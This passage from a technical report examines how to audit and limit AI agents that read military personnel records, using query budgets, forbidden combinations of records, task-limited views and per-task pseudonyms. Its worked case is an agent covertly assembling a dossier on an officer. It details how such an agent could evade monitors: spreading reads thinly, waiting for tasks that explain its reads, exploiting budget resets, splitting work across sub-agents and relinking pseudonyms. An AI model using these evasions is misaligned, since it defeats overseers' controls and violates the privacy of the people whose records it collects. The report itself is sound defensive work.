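| First access by an employee to a patient's file | The same, plus working groups and laboratory, medication and radiology records | About 73% |

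The large difference between the two pairs of results comes from repeat accesses. Once an employee has opened a patient's file, the software treats every later visit to it by that employee as explained. This makes the log easier for patients to understand, but after one improper visit, all the later ones also count as explained. The rule would be even less suitable for an agent service with a single identity, because the service has probably already opened something about most of the people it serves.

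Fabbri and LeFevre checked for false explanations by adding fake accesses that paired random employees with random patients. With one set of working groups, about 93 percent of the accesses that the software explained were real. This share fell to 66 percent when they added laboratory, medication and radiology records, because more data creates more chains between employees and patients, including accidental ones. Random pairs are easier to detect than real snooping, because a nosy employee is more likely to look up a colleague, whose file may have an innocent-looking link to the employee's department.

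### How many accesses would need review

If an audit of the worked case left 6 percent of the 60,000 accesses unexplained, reviewers would have 3,600 to examine each month, or 120 a day. At most 12 of the 3,600, or one in 300, would belong to the dossier. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 300 hours, roughly a month's work for two full-time employees.

That estimate is too favourable because it includes the repeat-access rule. At the 27 percent rate for first accesses, 16,200 accesses would need review, and finding the same 12 would take 1,350 hours. A personnel office might do better than the hospital, since its agents work from numbered tasks and forms. It could do worse if the auditor cannot search the systems that hold the relevant orders and case files.

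Reviewers can avoid most of this work by counting the unexplained accesses to each person's records. Across 20,000 people, 3,600 unexplained accesses average 0.18 per person and 16,200 average 0.81, so an officer whose records had 12 would rank near the top in either case. This works only if the reads used to build the dossier are unexplained, which depends on how the office defines an acceptable link.

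For the leave request, a rule that accepts any record about the requester would be too broad, because it would explain access to the captain's medical and disciplinary files as well as the clearance file. A better rule links the type of record to the type of task and accepts a clearance file only when the request includes travel abroad. Software can help find such rules. Fabbri and LeFevre's program extracted 277 patterns from six days of hospital data, which they thought few enough for an administrator to review.

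### Language models as auditors

A language model could compare a task with its access log without needing a planning model, a procedure diagram or a set of patterns. It would probably flag the opening of a clearance file for a domestic leave request. It would probably be much less useful against accumulation, because checking each action against the declared purpose made no measurable difference in Pandey and colleagues' calendar experiment.

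A plausible excuse could also mislead an AI auditor, so the auditor should compare the assignment with the list of accessed records before it sees the agent's explanation. The auditor usually needs only each record's type and its link to the task, and withholding the contents keeps it from accumulating the same sensitive material as the agent.

An auditor can check an agent's access by running the task again, which is impossible with physicians. The auditor could give a fresh copy of the agent the same leave request without access to the clearance file. If the decision stayed the same over many runs, reading the file was probably unnecessary. This check adapts Tschantz and colleagues' idea of a redundant action, although they did not test it on AI agents.

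Rerunning a task once can mislead the auditor, because even a required security check doesn't change the decision if it finds nothing. The auditor should therefore also rerun the task with a travel restriction in the file. If the restriction properly changes the decision, the agent had a legitimate reason to look. Ten reruns for each of 3,600 unexplained accesses would add 36,000 runs, three times the service's normal monthly workload, so an office would have to reserve them for the most suspicious cases.

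### The FBI's recorded reasons

The FBI's searches for Americans in foreign-intelligence data are a large practical test of written justifications. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed US agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual court orders. *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (NEPM, 2026) explains that the collection also contains Americans' messages, because some of those foreigners communicate with people in the United States. FBI staff could search the collection for a particular American without a warrant.

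The rules required each search to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. A 2024 law added that staff must record the facts supporting a search for an American and get prior approval from a supervisor or attorney. The FBI had already tightened its procedures in 2021. Its internal auditors found that 82 percent of sampled searches complied with the rules before those changes and 96 percent afterwards. If 4 percent of the agent service's 60,000 monthly accesses were improper, there would be 2,400 improper accesses a month.

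The number of searches fell much more sharply, from about 119,000 in the year to November 2022 to 5,518 in the year to November 2024. It then rose to 7,413 the following year, according to Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026). Requiring a written reason probably discourages casual searches, although the FBI changed several other procedures over the same period. The requirement would not discourage an agent in the same way, because an agent can write another justification with almost no effort.

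These totals depend on what the system counts as a search. In October 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general described a filter that had let FBI staff pick out particular people's messages without the system recording a search. An agent's log would have the same gap if it recorded that the agent opened a list but not that it then filtered the list to one officer.

A batch search runs many searches as one action, so one written reason may cover a long list of people and fit only some of them. *Congress Still Has a Chance To Curb Section 702 Surveillance Abuses* (Tuccille, 2026) reports that the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board named batch searches in 2023 among the most notable privacy risks of Section 702. An auditor reviewing an agent's batch search would need to check the reason against each person on the list.

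Outsiders have had difficulty checking the FBI's record. A later commentary, *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (Tuccille, 2026), describes a lawsuit in which the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, seeks documents about violations of the rules. The FBI disclosed that 39,650 pages might be relevant and planned to release the first 128 in August. The commentary also reports a sharp rise in 2025 in searches classed as sensitive, such as those about journalists and political or religious organisations. Some of these searches may have been justified, but the totals alone cannot show how many.

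A federal district court ruled in January 2025 that such searches ordinarily require a warrant, according to *Decoding 702*, an explainer from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to renew it. A post on Techdirt's *backdoor searches* page noted that the lapse might be temporary, and CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* described disagreement over the lapse's practical effect.

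### Thin spreading and the patient agent

In the thin version of the worked case, whether an audit detects the 12 extra reads depends mainly on how the officer is connected to the tasks. The table assumes that ordinary permissions allow the extra read and that the agent makes it during a step already under way.

| The officer's connection to the task | Planning | Replay | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
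| None | Violation | Accepted | Unexplained |
| Same unit as the person the task concerns | Violation | Accepted | Explained if a shared unit counts as a link |
| Subject of the task, which does not need the record | Violation | Accepted | Explained if any record about the subject counts |
| Subject of the task, which could need the record | Inconclusive | Accepted | Explained |

Planning gives the best results in the table, but only because it assumes an accurate model of every task. Explanation is easier to apply, and it works well when the agent reads about the officer during unrelated tasks, because all 12 reads would then be unexplained.

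A patient agent would wait for tasks that properly concern the officer and take one extra record during each. At 0.6 such tasks a month, it would need about 20 months to collect all 12 records in the dossier. Suppose, however, that the audit rule also accepts a read when the officer is in the same unit as the person the task concerns. In a unit of 100 people, about 60 tasks a month, or two a day, would concern someone in the unit. The agent could then complete the dossier in six days, and every read would have an accepted explanation.

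The last row of the table is the hardest to audit. If the officer often travels abroad, each leave request gives the agent a plausible reason to open the clearance file, and a careful reviewer would approve each read. The auditor can still check whether the agent opens the file more often for this officer than for others making similar requests. But the agent handles so few tasks about any one person that this evidence would accumulate about as slowly as the dossier.

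## Query budgets and forbidden combinations of records

A read passes an audit if there is a good enough reason for it, so an agent that always has one can keep reading about the same officer. A query budget caps how much an agent may read in a period, even when every read is justified.

To set a budget, an organisation has to decide what to count, what to add it up over, how much each item weighs and when the total returns to zero. With a budget for each subject, the system allows a new read r about subject s only if

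B(s) + w(r) ≤ τ,

where B(s) is the total weight of the reads about s in the current period, w(r) is the weight of the new one and τ is the ceiling. The running total in Pandey and colleagues' calendar experiment was a simple budget of this kind, which started again with each run.

### Thresholds on a named secret

In 1994, Motro and colleagues proposed naming the secrets in a database and limiting how much of each one a user may obtain. Each secret, which they call a concept, is the set of rows that a particular query would return. The system keeps three numbers for each concept: N, the number of rows it contains; T, the maximum number a user may obtain; and D, the number the user already has. It refuses any query that would raise D above T.

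Suppose the concept is the disciplinary findings on a headquarters' 40 officers, and T is 5. An agent asks for the findings on every captain in the brigade. Three of those captains belong to the headquarters, so D rises to 3. The agent then asks for the findings on everyone who transferred in May, including four headquarters officers, one of whom was already counted. The three new rows would bring D to 6, so the system refuses. Both queries "nibble" at the headquarters' findings, as Motro and colleagues put it, though neither looks like a request for them. The counter also stops an agent that breaks one large request into many small ones.

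Marks, Motro and Jajodia, in *Enhancing the Controlled Disclosure of Sensitive Information* (1996), blocked two ways of evading this counter. Suppose the secret group is the members of the legal office who are under investigation. In a join attack, the agent requests one list of everyone in the office and another of everyone under investigation, then finds the names on both. In a complement attack, it requests everyone in the office and then only those not under investigation, and checks who is missing from the second list. To stop both attacks, the system has to count any query that returns the names of people who might be in the secret group. Nearly unique details, such as home addresses, may have to count as names.

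The researchers argue that this defeats every attack that relies on queries alone, although someone with outside knowledge may still infer the secret. However, an ordinary request for the legal office's staff list now uses up the budget. If the organisation has to publish that list, the complement attack works again. In that case, they recommend widening the concept so that queries about the office's other members also count.

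The counter limits how many people an agent may learn about, but could fail badly to limit what it learns about one person. Marks and colleagues count each row against a user's budget only once, even if later queries return other parts of it. If the database keeps one row per officer, an agent that has read an officer's pay grade can read the diagnosis and the disciplinary finding without using more of its budget, so the whole dossier uses one unit. Limiting dossiers requires making each officer a separate concept, with one row for each record, which means 20,000 concepts in the worked case. Counting each row once is then sensible, because rereading an unchanged pay statement reveals nothing new.

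### When one record rules out another

A limit on the number of records a user may open does not restrict which records the user combines. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), formalised a rule from finance that does. An analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans may not see a competitor's. The rule groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A new analyst may open any company's files, but may not then open those of another company in the same class. The software records which files each user has opened, and grants a request only if the file belongs to a company the user has already chosen or to a class in which the user has opened nothing.

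For personnel records, different kinds of record about one officer take the place of the competing companies. Suppose again that six systems each hold two of the 12 extra records. If all six conflict, the agent can obtain only two records. If only the medical, disciplinary and clearance files conflict, it can obtain the six records in pay, travel and family plus two from whichever sensitive system it opens first, for a total of eight. Spreading the reads over months does not help the agent, because its access history never expires.

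The permanent history also causes practical problems. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class, or nobody can open some of the files. Three conflicting kinds of personnel record would need at least three agents. A service that opened an officer's medical file in January could never work on the officer's clearance in June. Assigning each agent to one kind of sensitive record in advance avoids this, but the agent can then no longer choose which kind to open first.

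Brewer and Nash also let a user write to a company's files only if the user cannot read another company's confidential information. Without such a rule, a medical agent could copy a diagnosis into a travel note that the disciplinary agent reads. Applied strictly, the rule would stop an agent that reads both travel and pay records from writing to either, so it could not settle a claim. A personnel office would probably have to allow some writing through fixed forms that have no room for a diagnosis.

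Brewer and Nash also warn against keeping a separate history for each user-program pair, since a user could then open one company's files with one program and a competitor's files with another. Sub-agents create the same loophole if each one starts with a blank history.

### Why statistical budgets do not transfer directly

Much of the older research on query limits concerns databases that release only statistics. Suppose such a database refuses to give totals for groups of fewer than five people, and a unit has 12 majors, one of whom is a woman. Subtracting the men's total debt from the total for all 12 reveals her debt. A tracker attack generalises this by adding people to a group that is too small to query, then subtracting their total from the result.

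Differential privacy defends against such attacks by adding enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution. A method M provides it with parameter ε if, for any two databases X and X′ that differ in one person and any set of answers S,

Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives more protection. The privacy losses from successive answers add up to at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ, so an organisation can set a total budget and stop answering when it runs out.

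A differential privacy budget relies on noise added to each answer, which makes it unsuitable for looking up one person's record. If travel claims can reach $5,000 and ε is 1, the standard method adds an error averaging $5,000 to a total. That error changes the average of 20,000 claims by about 25 cents, but it would make an answer about one sergeant's $400 claim useless. An exact answer about a named person has no finite ε, so there is no meaningful privacy loss to add up. A personnel office can still give each query a score and cap the total, provided the scores measure something other than privacy loss.

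### Weighting what each read reveals

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PLANTWIN*, use an additive budget without the noise. In their system, a cloud-based model plans work on private files from reduced descriptions of them, and a local gatekeeper controls how much of each description the model receives. Every newly disclosed field has a weight. A file's broad type costs 0.5, its sensitivity level 1, its specific role 2 and a link to another file 3. For each object o, the gatekeeper refuses a disclosure if

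B(o) + Δ(o) > τ(o),

where B(o) is the total so far and Δ(o) is the weight of the new fields. Repeating a field costs nothing.

The total carries over between tasks in the same session. In a test with one session of 58 tasks, the budgets ran out and the gatekeeper excluded eight objects completely. The design does not carry the total into the next session, and the proof about linking sessions applies the ceiling to each one separately. The design relies partly on giving files new random identifiers each time, which makes it harder to recognise a file across sessions. This would not protect personnel records, because they name their subjects. An agent could use the full ceiling in every session and combine the results.

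Yu and colleagues chose their weights to limit identification. They prove that if a field can divide the possible objects into at most b groups, and its weight is at least ln b, then using τ of the budget leaves at least a fraction e^(−τ) of those objects. Their prototype's default weights do not meet this condition, so the proof does not cover it. A file's type can take six values, which requires a weight of up to ln 6 (about 1.8), and even a division into two groups requires 0.69, but the prototype assigns a weight of 0.5.

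An agent reading personnel records already knows who the officer is, so the weights should reflect possible harm. Suppose pay and travel records count for 1 point each, family records for 2, and medical, disciplinary and clearance records for 4, with a ceiling of 12. After three ordinary pay and travel reads, the agent has 9 points left, enough for two disciplinary records and a pay statement, or for all six extra pay, travel and family records. An unweighted ceiling with room for five reads would let it take the five most sensitive records. Summing the weights still doesn't account for what two records reveal together, but an office could add extra points when a read completes a sensitive pair, much as PlanTwin gives links the highest weight.

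### Histories and budgets in agent systems

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) uses both forbidden combinations and budgets, and enforces them outside the model. The policy lists pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session, such as reading confidential documents and sending external email. It also lists longer sequences, because an agent could read a document, write a copy and then send the copy internally without completing any forbidden pair. When an agent delegates work, the sub-agent can have fewer permissions and more forbidden combinations than its parent, but not the reverse. Any budget the parent has already used also counts against the sub-agent.

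Muruaga proves that no forbidden outcome can occur if the list of forbidden combinations is complete and the system decides requests one at a time. In a simulation, all 544 attempted data thefts succeeded without protection. The full list stopped every attempt, but removing one pair from it let 39.9 percent succeed.

The forbidden pairs are defined by type of action, regardless of whose record the agent reads. If reading any record counts as a single type, the 12 extra reads about the officer contain no forbidden pair. If reading a medical record and reading a disciplinary record are separate types, the policy can forbid the pair, but that also stops an agent from handling one sergeant's fitness report and another's reprimand in the same session. A rule against dossiers has to check whose records the agent reads as well as what type they are.

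The history also covers only one session. Muruaga tested an attack that reads data in one session and sends it in another, and the system allowed it, as expected from its design. The thin version of the worked case exploits the same gap if each task starts a new session.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) limits how often an agent may use a permission during a task. A request to pay one bill, for example, authorises one payment to one recipient, and the system refuses a repeat. Reads are exempt, which is reasonable for the attacks the paper mainly covers, in which hostile text causes an agent to redirect a payment or send data to a stranger. But an agent assembles a dossier entirely through reads, so a personnel office could use the same method of accounting and count reads as well.

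### Choosing the ceiling

In the concentrated version of the worked case, a limit of six records per task would let the agent read only one extra record, if it first makes the five reads its task requires. In the thin version, the agent never reads more than six records per task, so the limit would not stop it.

A limit of eight records per subject in any 30 days works much better against the thin version. The officer's three ordinary accesses leave room for about five extra records, and the system refuses the other seven. But it also refuses legitimate work. If accesses arrive independently at a steady average of three a month, they follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance that a person needs more than eight is

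1 − Σ e^(−3) 3^k / k! ≈ 0.0038, with the sum running from k = 0 to 8.

This is about 76 of the 20,000 people each month.

Real accesses come in groups, which makes this worse. Each task takes five reads, so two tasks in a month need ten, and the system stops the second task after three. At the earlier estimate of 0.6 tasks per person per month, this would happen to 2,438 people.

| Ceiling per subject | Extra records the agent gets after three ordinary reads | People blocked if reads are independent | People blocked if reads come in fives |
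|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 670 | 2,438 |
| 8 | 5 | 76 | 2,438 |
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 462 |
| 12 | 9 | Fewer than 1 | 462 |
| 15 | 12 | Fewer than 1 | 67 |

The last column's figures for the higher ceilings are probably still too low, because tasks also cluster. An officer moving overseas may need new orders, travel, family housing and medical screening within two weeks. Illness and promotion cause similar bursts. The people most likely to reach the ceiling are therefore often those for whom a delay matters most. About 55 percent of people would have no task in a given month, so the agent could query any of them up to the full ceiling.

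A ceiling high enough to block almost no one also lets the agent finish the dossier. An office could avoid much of this problem by counting only reads that other records do not explain, using links like those in Fabbri and LeFevre's hospital audit. At the rates estimated earlier, a person would average 0.18 unexplained reads a month under good rules and 0.81 under poor ones. A ceiling of three unexplained reads would stop the agent after about three extra records. If unexplained reads are independent, it would also block roughly one person a month under the good rules and 190 under the poor ones. The system would have to look for the explanation before releasing the record, and the method fails if the agent waits for tasks that explain its extra reads.

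### Splitting, simultaneous requests and resets

Using more agents gets around a ceiling set for each one. If 20 agents may each read eight records about the officer, together they may read 160. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method, which gives every user a separate account and so can't stop several users from pooling what they learn. The officer's total should therefore count reads by every agent in the service.

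Sub-agents have to share a single read budget with their parent while they work. Copying the parent's count of reads used to each sub-agent at the start is not enough. If a parent that has used two of its eight reads starts two sub-agents this way, each of the three agents has six reads left, and the total can reach 20.

Simultaneous requests can exceed even a shared limit. Suppose the officer's total is seven, with one read remaining, and ten sub-agents each request another record at the same moment. If the system checks all ten requests before it records any of them, it approves them all and the total reaches 17. Li and colleagues prevent this by checking the limit and reserving the use in one indivisible step. If each subject has a separate budget, only requests about the same person would have to wait for one another, so the delay should be small.

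A request may also time out, leaving it unclear whether it succeeded. Li and colleagues keep the reserved use on hold until the outcome is known, and return it if the action did not happen. Zhou and Zhang note that, for purchases, releasing the allowance too soon may permit an extra purchase, while holding it indefinitely may block useful work. A refund can sometimes correct an extra purchase, but nothing can reverse a disclosure, so the budget should count a read with an unknown outcome until the record system confirms that it sent nothing.

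If the total resets on the first of each month, an agent can read eight records on the last day of one month and eight more the next morning. A rolling period, which always covers the previous 30 days, prevents this, but the agent can still collect the records more slowly. If the limit leaves room for five extra reads in any 30 days, the agent could take five on day 1, five on day 31 and the last two on day 61. Adding a yearly ceiling would help little, because 12 extra reads would be hard to distinguish from a busy year. The officer would make about 36 ordinary accesses in a year, with a standard deviation of at least six.

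How often a query budget resets should depend on how long the agent can keep what it reads. A short period is reasonable if the agent starts each task with nothing saved from earlier ones. If its notes last for years, a 30-day total understates what it holds. An office could use a rolling total for routine records and keep a permanent access history, as in the Chinese Wall model, for medical, disciplinary and clearance files.

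### What a refusal reveals

A shared query budget leaks some information about everyone else's work. Suppose the shared ceiling is eight reads about an officer and the system refuses an agent's third. The agent can work out that others have recently made six, which may point to a move, an illness or an investigation.

A refusal can also reveal the information it is meant to protect. The algorithm that Marks and colleagues describe computes a query's answer before deciding whether to release it. Once D equals T, the system refuses any query that matches a new row but still answers one that doesn't. If an agent then asks whether a particular member of the legal office is under investigation, the agent can infer from a refusal that the person is, because the system would otherwise return an empty answer.

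*Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*, by Biskup and Bonatti, addresses such reasoning formally. Its framework assumes that users combine new answers with earlier ones and with what they already know, and it covers systems that refuse to answer, lie or do both. A false answer can hide that the system is withholding something, but false information about a soldier's allergies could be far more harmful than a dossier. For personnel records, it's safer to decide whether to refuse based on the request alone, not the records' contents, and to deduct the same amount from the query budget whether or not a matching record exists. The refusal should not state how much of the budget remains.

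An agent could still discover the ceiling by testing it on an unimportant subject. The log should therefore record refused requests, because a series of them about people unrelated to the agent's tasks would be a warning sign.

### Blocking the read or asking a person

Muruaga compared strict refusal with simulated human approval in 949 test cases that paired an ordinary task with an attempted attack. Refusing every action that needed approval reduced the share of tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points. The reduction was 8.6 points when approval was simulated in cases where its absence was the only obstacle. Both figures include the effects of the system's other checks, so neither shows how much a query budget alone would reduce task completion.

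In the worked case, a ceiling of eight would send a supervisor two or three people's cases a day if accesses were independent, which is few enough to examine properly. If reads came in groups of five, it would send about 81 a day, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take roughly 200 hours a month. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, which weakens the scrutiny that approval is supposed to provide. A supervisor with 81 requests a day would probably approve the dossier reads along with the rest.

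The office could require the supervisor's review only for reads that complete a sensitive combination, such as a disciplinary file after a medical one, and let a second routine pay task proceed. The supervisor also needs to see everything the service has recently read about the officer. Each extra read can look ordinary on its own, so a supervisor who sees only the latest request can't tell why it needs review.

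When no supervisor is available, the system could release as many records as the budget allows and withhold the rest. Marks and colleagues consider this option but leave open which rows to release and whether to tell the user that some are missing. The system should tell an agent settling a travel claim that records are missing, because the agent might otherwise reject a valid claim when the receipt has been withheld.

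## Data views limited to one task

A query budget limits how many records an agent may read, but each read still returns the whole record. A task-limited view shows only the data that one task needs. For a leave request, it might show a balance of 14 days instead of the whole leave file.

### Four levels of restriction

In the earlier case, a captain asks for ten days of leave to travel within the country. The personnel office can restrict what the agent sees at four levels, from whole systems down to a single answer.

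The coarsest restriction is to withhold a tool or the credential it needs. An agent processing domestic leave doesn't need the clearance system, because domestic leave requires no security check. But with only the leave tool, the agent could still open anyone's leave file.

Limiting rows restricts the view to the captain's records. The database adds a condition to every query, so a request for all leave balances returns only the captain's. Row limits work poorly for the duty roster, because whether the unit can spare the captain depends on who else is away.

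Limiting fields hides the parts of the captain's file that the decision does not need, such as the home address and the reasons for past sick leave. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes software that reduces the data agents send to outside services by removing a value, making it more general, substituting another value or cutting text short. The same operations would suit records that agents read. A view could drop a diagnosis, show a month instead of a date and replace a name with a code.

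The strictest option is to return only a computed answer. Ordinary software checks the balance and the roster against the leave rules and returns "eligible: yes" to the agent. The agent never sees the roster, so the absences of the captain's colleagues stay private too. NIST's digital identity guidelines similarly distinguish an attribute's value from a value derived from it.

Computed answers protect much less if the agent can choose the questions. If it can ask whether an officer's debts exceed any figure it chooses, it can find any whole-dollar total below $131,072 with 17 yes-or-no answers by halving the range each time. The office should therefore fix the questions in advance. Even the answer to a fixed question can be revealing, since "fit to deploy: no" may point to a medical problem.

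When a task-limited view keeps a record such as a clearance file from the agent, reviewers have no read to match across systems, no alert to review and no motive to work out. Monitoring usually finds an improper read only after the agent has the information. But a view that wrongly hides a record stops the task, whereas a monitor's false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes. If the view is too broad, the extra reads look authorised.

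### Applying the limits outside the model

Agents are poor at limiting themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30 percent of cases. Training helps somewhat. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) describes a small model trained to take only the authority a task required, which cut excesses by 7 percentage points in a 400-task study. The paper concludes that such training does not replace permission gates.

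Relying on the model to enforce row limits is also risky. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tested whether four models kept their database queries within the rows a role was allowed to see. GPT-5 broke the limit in 2.2 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2.8 percent, GPT-4o mini in 26 percent and DeepSeek-Coder in 50 percent. Newer models may do better, but even a 2.2 percent rate would affect about 260 of the 12,000 monthly tasks in the worked case, and an agent trying to assemble a dossier would break the limit on purpose.

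*FactGate* (Wu, 2026) puts the limits in a gateway between the agent and the database. Each approved task gets a signed grant that specifies the rows, fields and operations it may use. In 36 trial runs, an ordinary agent completed its legitimate work every time, after the gateway had refused one overly broad listing. This suggests that agents can often adapt when a view is narrower than expected.

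The gateway is less flexible than a normal database. It accepted only 22 of 40 new queries written by a language model, and accepted queries took 22 to 144 times as long as direct ones. For a personnel office, the refusals matter more than the delay. The 144-fold slowdown was from about one millisecond to 130, and if all 60,000 monthly accesses took 130 milliseconds each, they would need roughly two hours of computing a month.

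Wu's guarantee covers a single approved task and its sub-agents, so the agent in the thin version of the worked case would get a new allowance for each task. This weakness is common. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies limits on aggregation as one of the two main unsolved problems.

Field limits can also fail when an agent reuses a stored result from an earlier task. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) addresses this with software that reads each database query and records every table and column the query uses. Because the software writes this record, the agent cannot omit a column from it. A check can then block reuse of any result that draws on columns not allowed for the new task. The test with a real agent involved only nine exchanges, so it shows that the method can work but not how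 often it fails.

### Predicting permissions from the task's wording

When a request is written in free text, the system has to determine which view applies. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether a small language model could predict the permissions a task needs from its description. The dataset contains 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Labels show which of 15 permissions each task requires, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

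Each of the 15 permissions counts for one to three points depending on its risk, for a total of 31. The table shows how much of this exposure each set of controls removed, relative to an agent that holds every permission for every task.

| Controls | Exposure removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Department role limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
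| Both, plus forbidden combinations | 84.4% | 23% |
| The same, without departmental exceptions | 85.0% | 28% |

The exposure score rises with every permission removed, even one the task needs, so an agent with no permissions would score 100 percent. Adding role limits to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 points only because the limits removed permissions that two tasks needed. The remaining exposure is a more informative measure. The classifier left about 4.9 points per task, of which only about 0.5 were unnecessary.

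If 23 percent of tasks failed, 92 of the 400 daily tasks in the worked case would stop or need a person to grant more access, which would be hard for a busy office to handle. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld a needed permission from only 11 percent of tasks, but it granted an unnecessary one in 42 percent, compared with 23 percent for the small model. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should fail fewer than 10 percent of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that few of its grants are unnecessary. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

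Database reading was the most over-granted permission, accounting for 25 percent of unnecessary grants and 34 percent of the excess risk. Noyan proposes splitting it into separate permissions for more and less sensitive data. For dossiers, the larger problem is that permission to read a database does not limit whose rows the agent may read. Nearly every personnel task involves reading a database, so even a perfect classifier would nearly always grant the permission, and the agent in the thin version could then make all 12 extra reads.

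The forbidden combinations were meant as a backstop. They barred an agent from having database access together with either outbound web requests or external email, and from having access to uploaded files together with web requests. Some departments had exceptions because their normal work required a forbidden pair. With these exceptions, the rules had no effect on the small classifier's permissions because it never granted a forbidden pair. Without them, the rules removed permissions in seven of the 100 test tasks, and in six of those the classifier had granted the removed permission correctly.

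Noyan also tested the rules with the classifier switched off, as if an attacker had bypassed it. The rules removed 11.5 to 13.6 percent of the exposure in three departments and none in the other three. In the three affected departments, they also blocked 6 to 31 percent of legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the pair but failed because their department's role included both. A rule that applied only when an agent tried to use the second permission would avoid most of these failures, although Noyan did not test one.

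Each of these combinations pairs access to data with a way to send something out, so they address leakage rather than the collection of a dossier.

### A description in place of the data

PlanTwin, the system by Yu and colleagues whose cumulative budget was discussed earlier, creates reduced descriptions of private files in four steps. Software on the user's own machine first identifies each file's type and possible uses. It then deletes names, passwords and other identifiers, and replaces exact values with broad ones, so that a date becomes "recent". Finally, it puts the result into a fixed format that doesn't allow free text.

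The cloud model might receive only a description of artifact 17 as a restricted, medium-sized requirements document containing tables and dates. It returns a plan, such as comparing artifact 17 with another document. The local software carries out the plan on the real files and reduces the results to the same kind of description before sending them back.

Yu and colleagues tested this on 60 invented tasks in ten areas, including debugging and database administration. None of the sensitive items in the files reached the cloud models. Plan quality with Kimi K2.5 was 0.843 out of 1 when the model saw the full files and 0.808 when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash's score dropped more, from 0.832 to 0.689. The score measures whether a plan chose the expected operations, so it does not show that the work would have succeeded.

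The fixed form seems to provide most of the protection. No sensitive item got through even when the researchers skipped the step that deletes identifiers. Ordinary redaction software, which searches text for recognisable identifiers and deletes them, missed 16.5 percent of sensitive items overall and 88 percent in coding tasks. It could also miss sensitive details in personnel files, where a commander's comments may identify someone without using a name.

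PlanTwin is designed to keep an outside model from seeing the code, logs and documents that most of its tasks involve. It was not built for personnel data, but a personnel office could divide the work the same way, with the agent deciding which steps a case needs and ordinary software reading the records. That would suit leave and travel claims better than a disciplinary appeal, which depends on details that a fixed form would lose.

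### A new code for each task

Even with narrow views, an agent can remember what each task properly showed it. An agent that keeps notes between tasks and makes three legitimate accesses a month to an officer's record would see about 36 pieces of it in a year, and could combine them without any unnecessary reads. The most relevant defence against collection spread thinly over time is therefore to make the pieces difficult to join.

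When a task starts, a gateway can give each person in it a random code, such as K7M2. The code replaces the name and identification number in every record the agent receives. If the agent asks to approve K7M2's leave, for example, the gateway translates the code back before updating the person's record. The code expires when the task ends, and the next task about the same person uses a new one.

Only the access log keeps the true identity, in the protected form described earlier. The log must use the same identifier for a person in every task so that a monitor can count reads by subject. The codes shown to the agent must change between tasks so that it cannot link a person's records. In the thin version of the worked case, the agent would receive the 12 extra records under 12 different codes, as if they belonged to 12 people. It also could not look up the officer by name during someone else's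 task.

Similar arrangements exist for user accounts and medical research. CSF Tools' *IA-4(8): Pairwise Pseudonymous Identifiers* reproduces a NIST security control that gives each service a different, unguessable identifier for the same user, to discourage tracking and profiling. NIST includes the control in none of its standard sets, so it is optional. In an example from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), research groups receive coded data for an approved project, and a separate trust centre holds the means to match the codes.

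Yu and colleagues give a way to measure how well such codes work. An observer sees the data from two sessions and judges whether the same object appears in both. The sessions are unlinkable to degree ε if

ln( Pr[match | same object] / Pr[match | different objects] ) ≤ ε,

where "match" means that the observer judges the objects to be the same. A smaller ε gives better protection, and at zero a match is no more likely for the same object than for different ones.

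They prove that, with new random identifiers, ε depends on the other fields visible in both sessions. If those fields can take N equally likely combinations, ε equals ln N. When the sessions have no fields in common, N is 1 and ε is 0. With 4,800 combinations, ε is about 8.5, so a match can be 4,800 times as likely when the object is the same as when it is different. Changing the identifier is therefore not enough to prevent linking if the rest of the record stays recognisable.

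### How other fields undo the code

Suppose the agent knows the officer's rank, base, birth month and sex, and its tasks display all four. With ten ranks, 20 bases, 12 months and two sexes, there are

10 × 20 × 12 × 2 = 4,800

combinations, or cells. If 20,000 people are spread evenly and independently over C cells, the chance that a given person is alone in theirs is

(1 − 1/C)^19,999 ≈ e^(−20,000/C).

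With 4,800 cells, the chance is about 1.5 percent. Adding a birth year with 25 possible values gives 120,000 cells and raises the chance to about 85 percent.

The agent can start a file without being certain that a task concerns the officer. If everyone has the same number of tasks, the chance that a task matching the officer's details is really about the officer is roughly 1/(1 + n), where n is the expected number of other people who share those details.

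| Fields the agent sees | Cells | Others expected in the officer's cell | People alone in their cell | Chance that a matching task concerns the officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank and base | 200 | 100 | Almost none | 1% |
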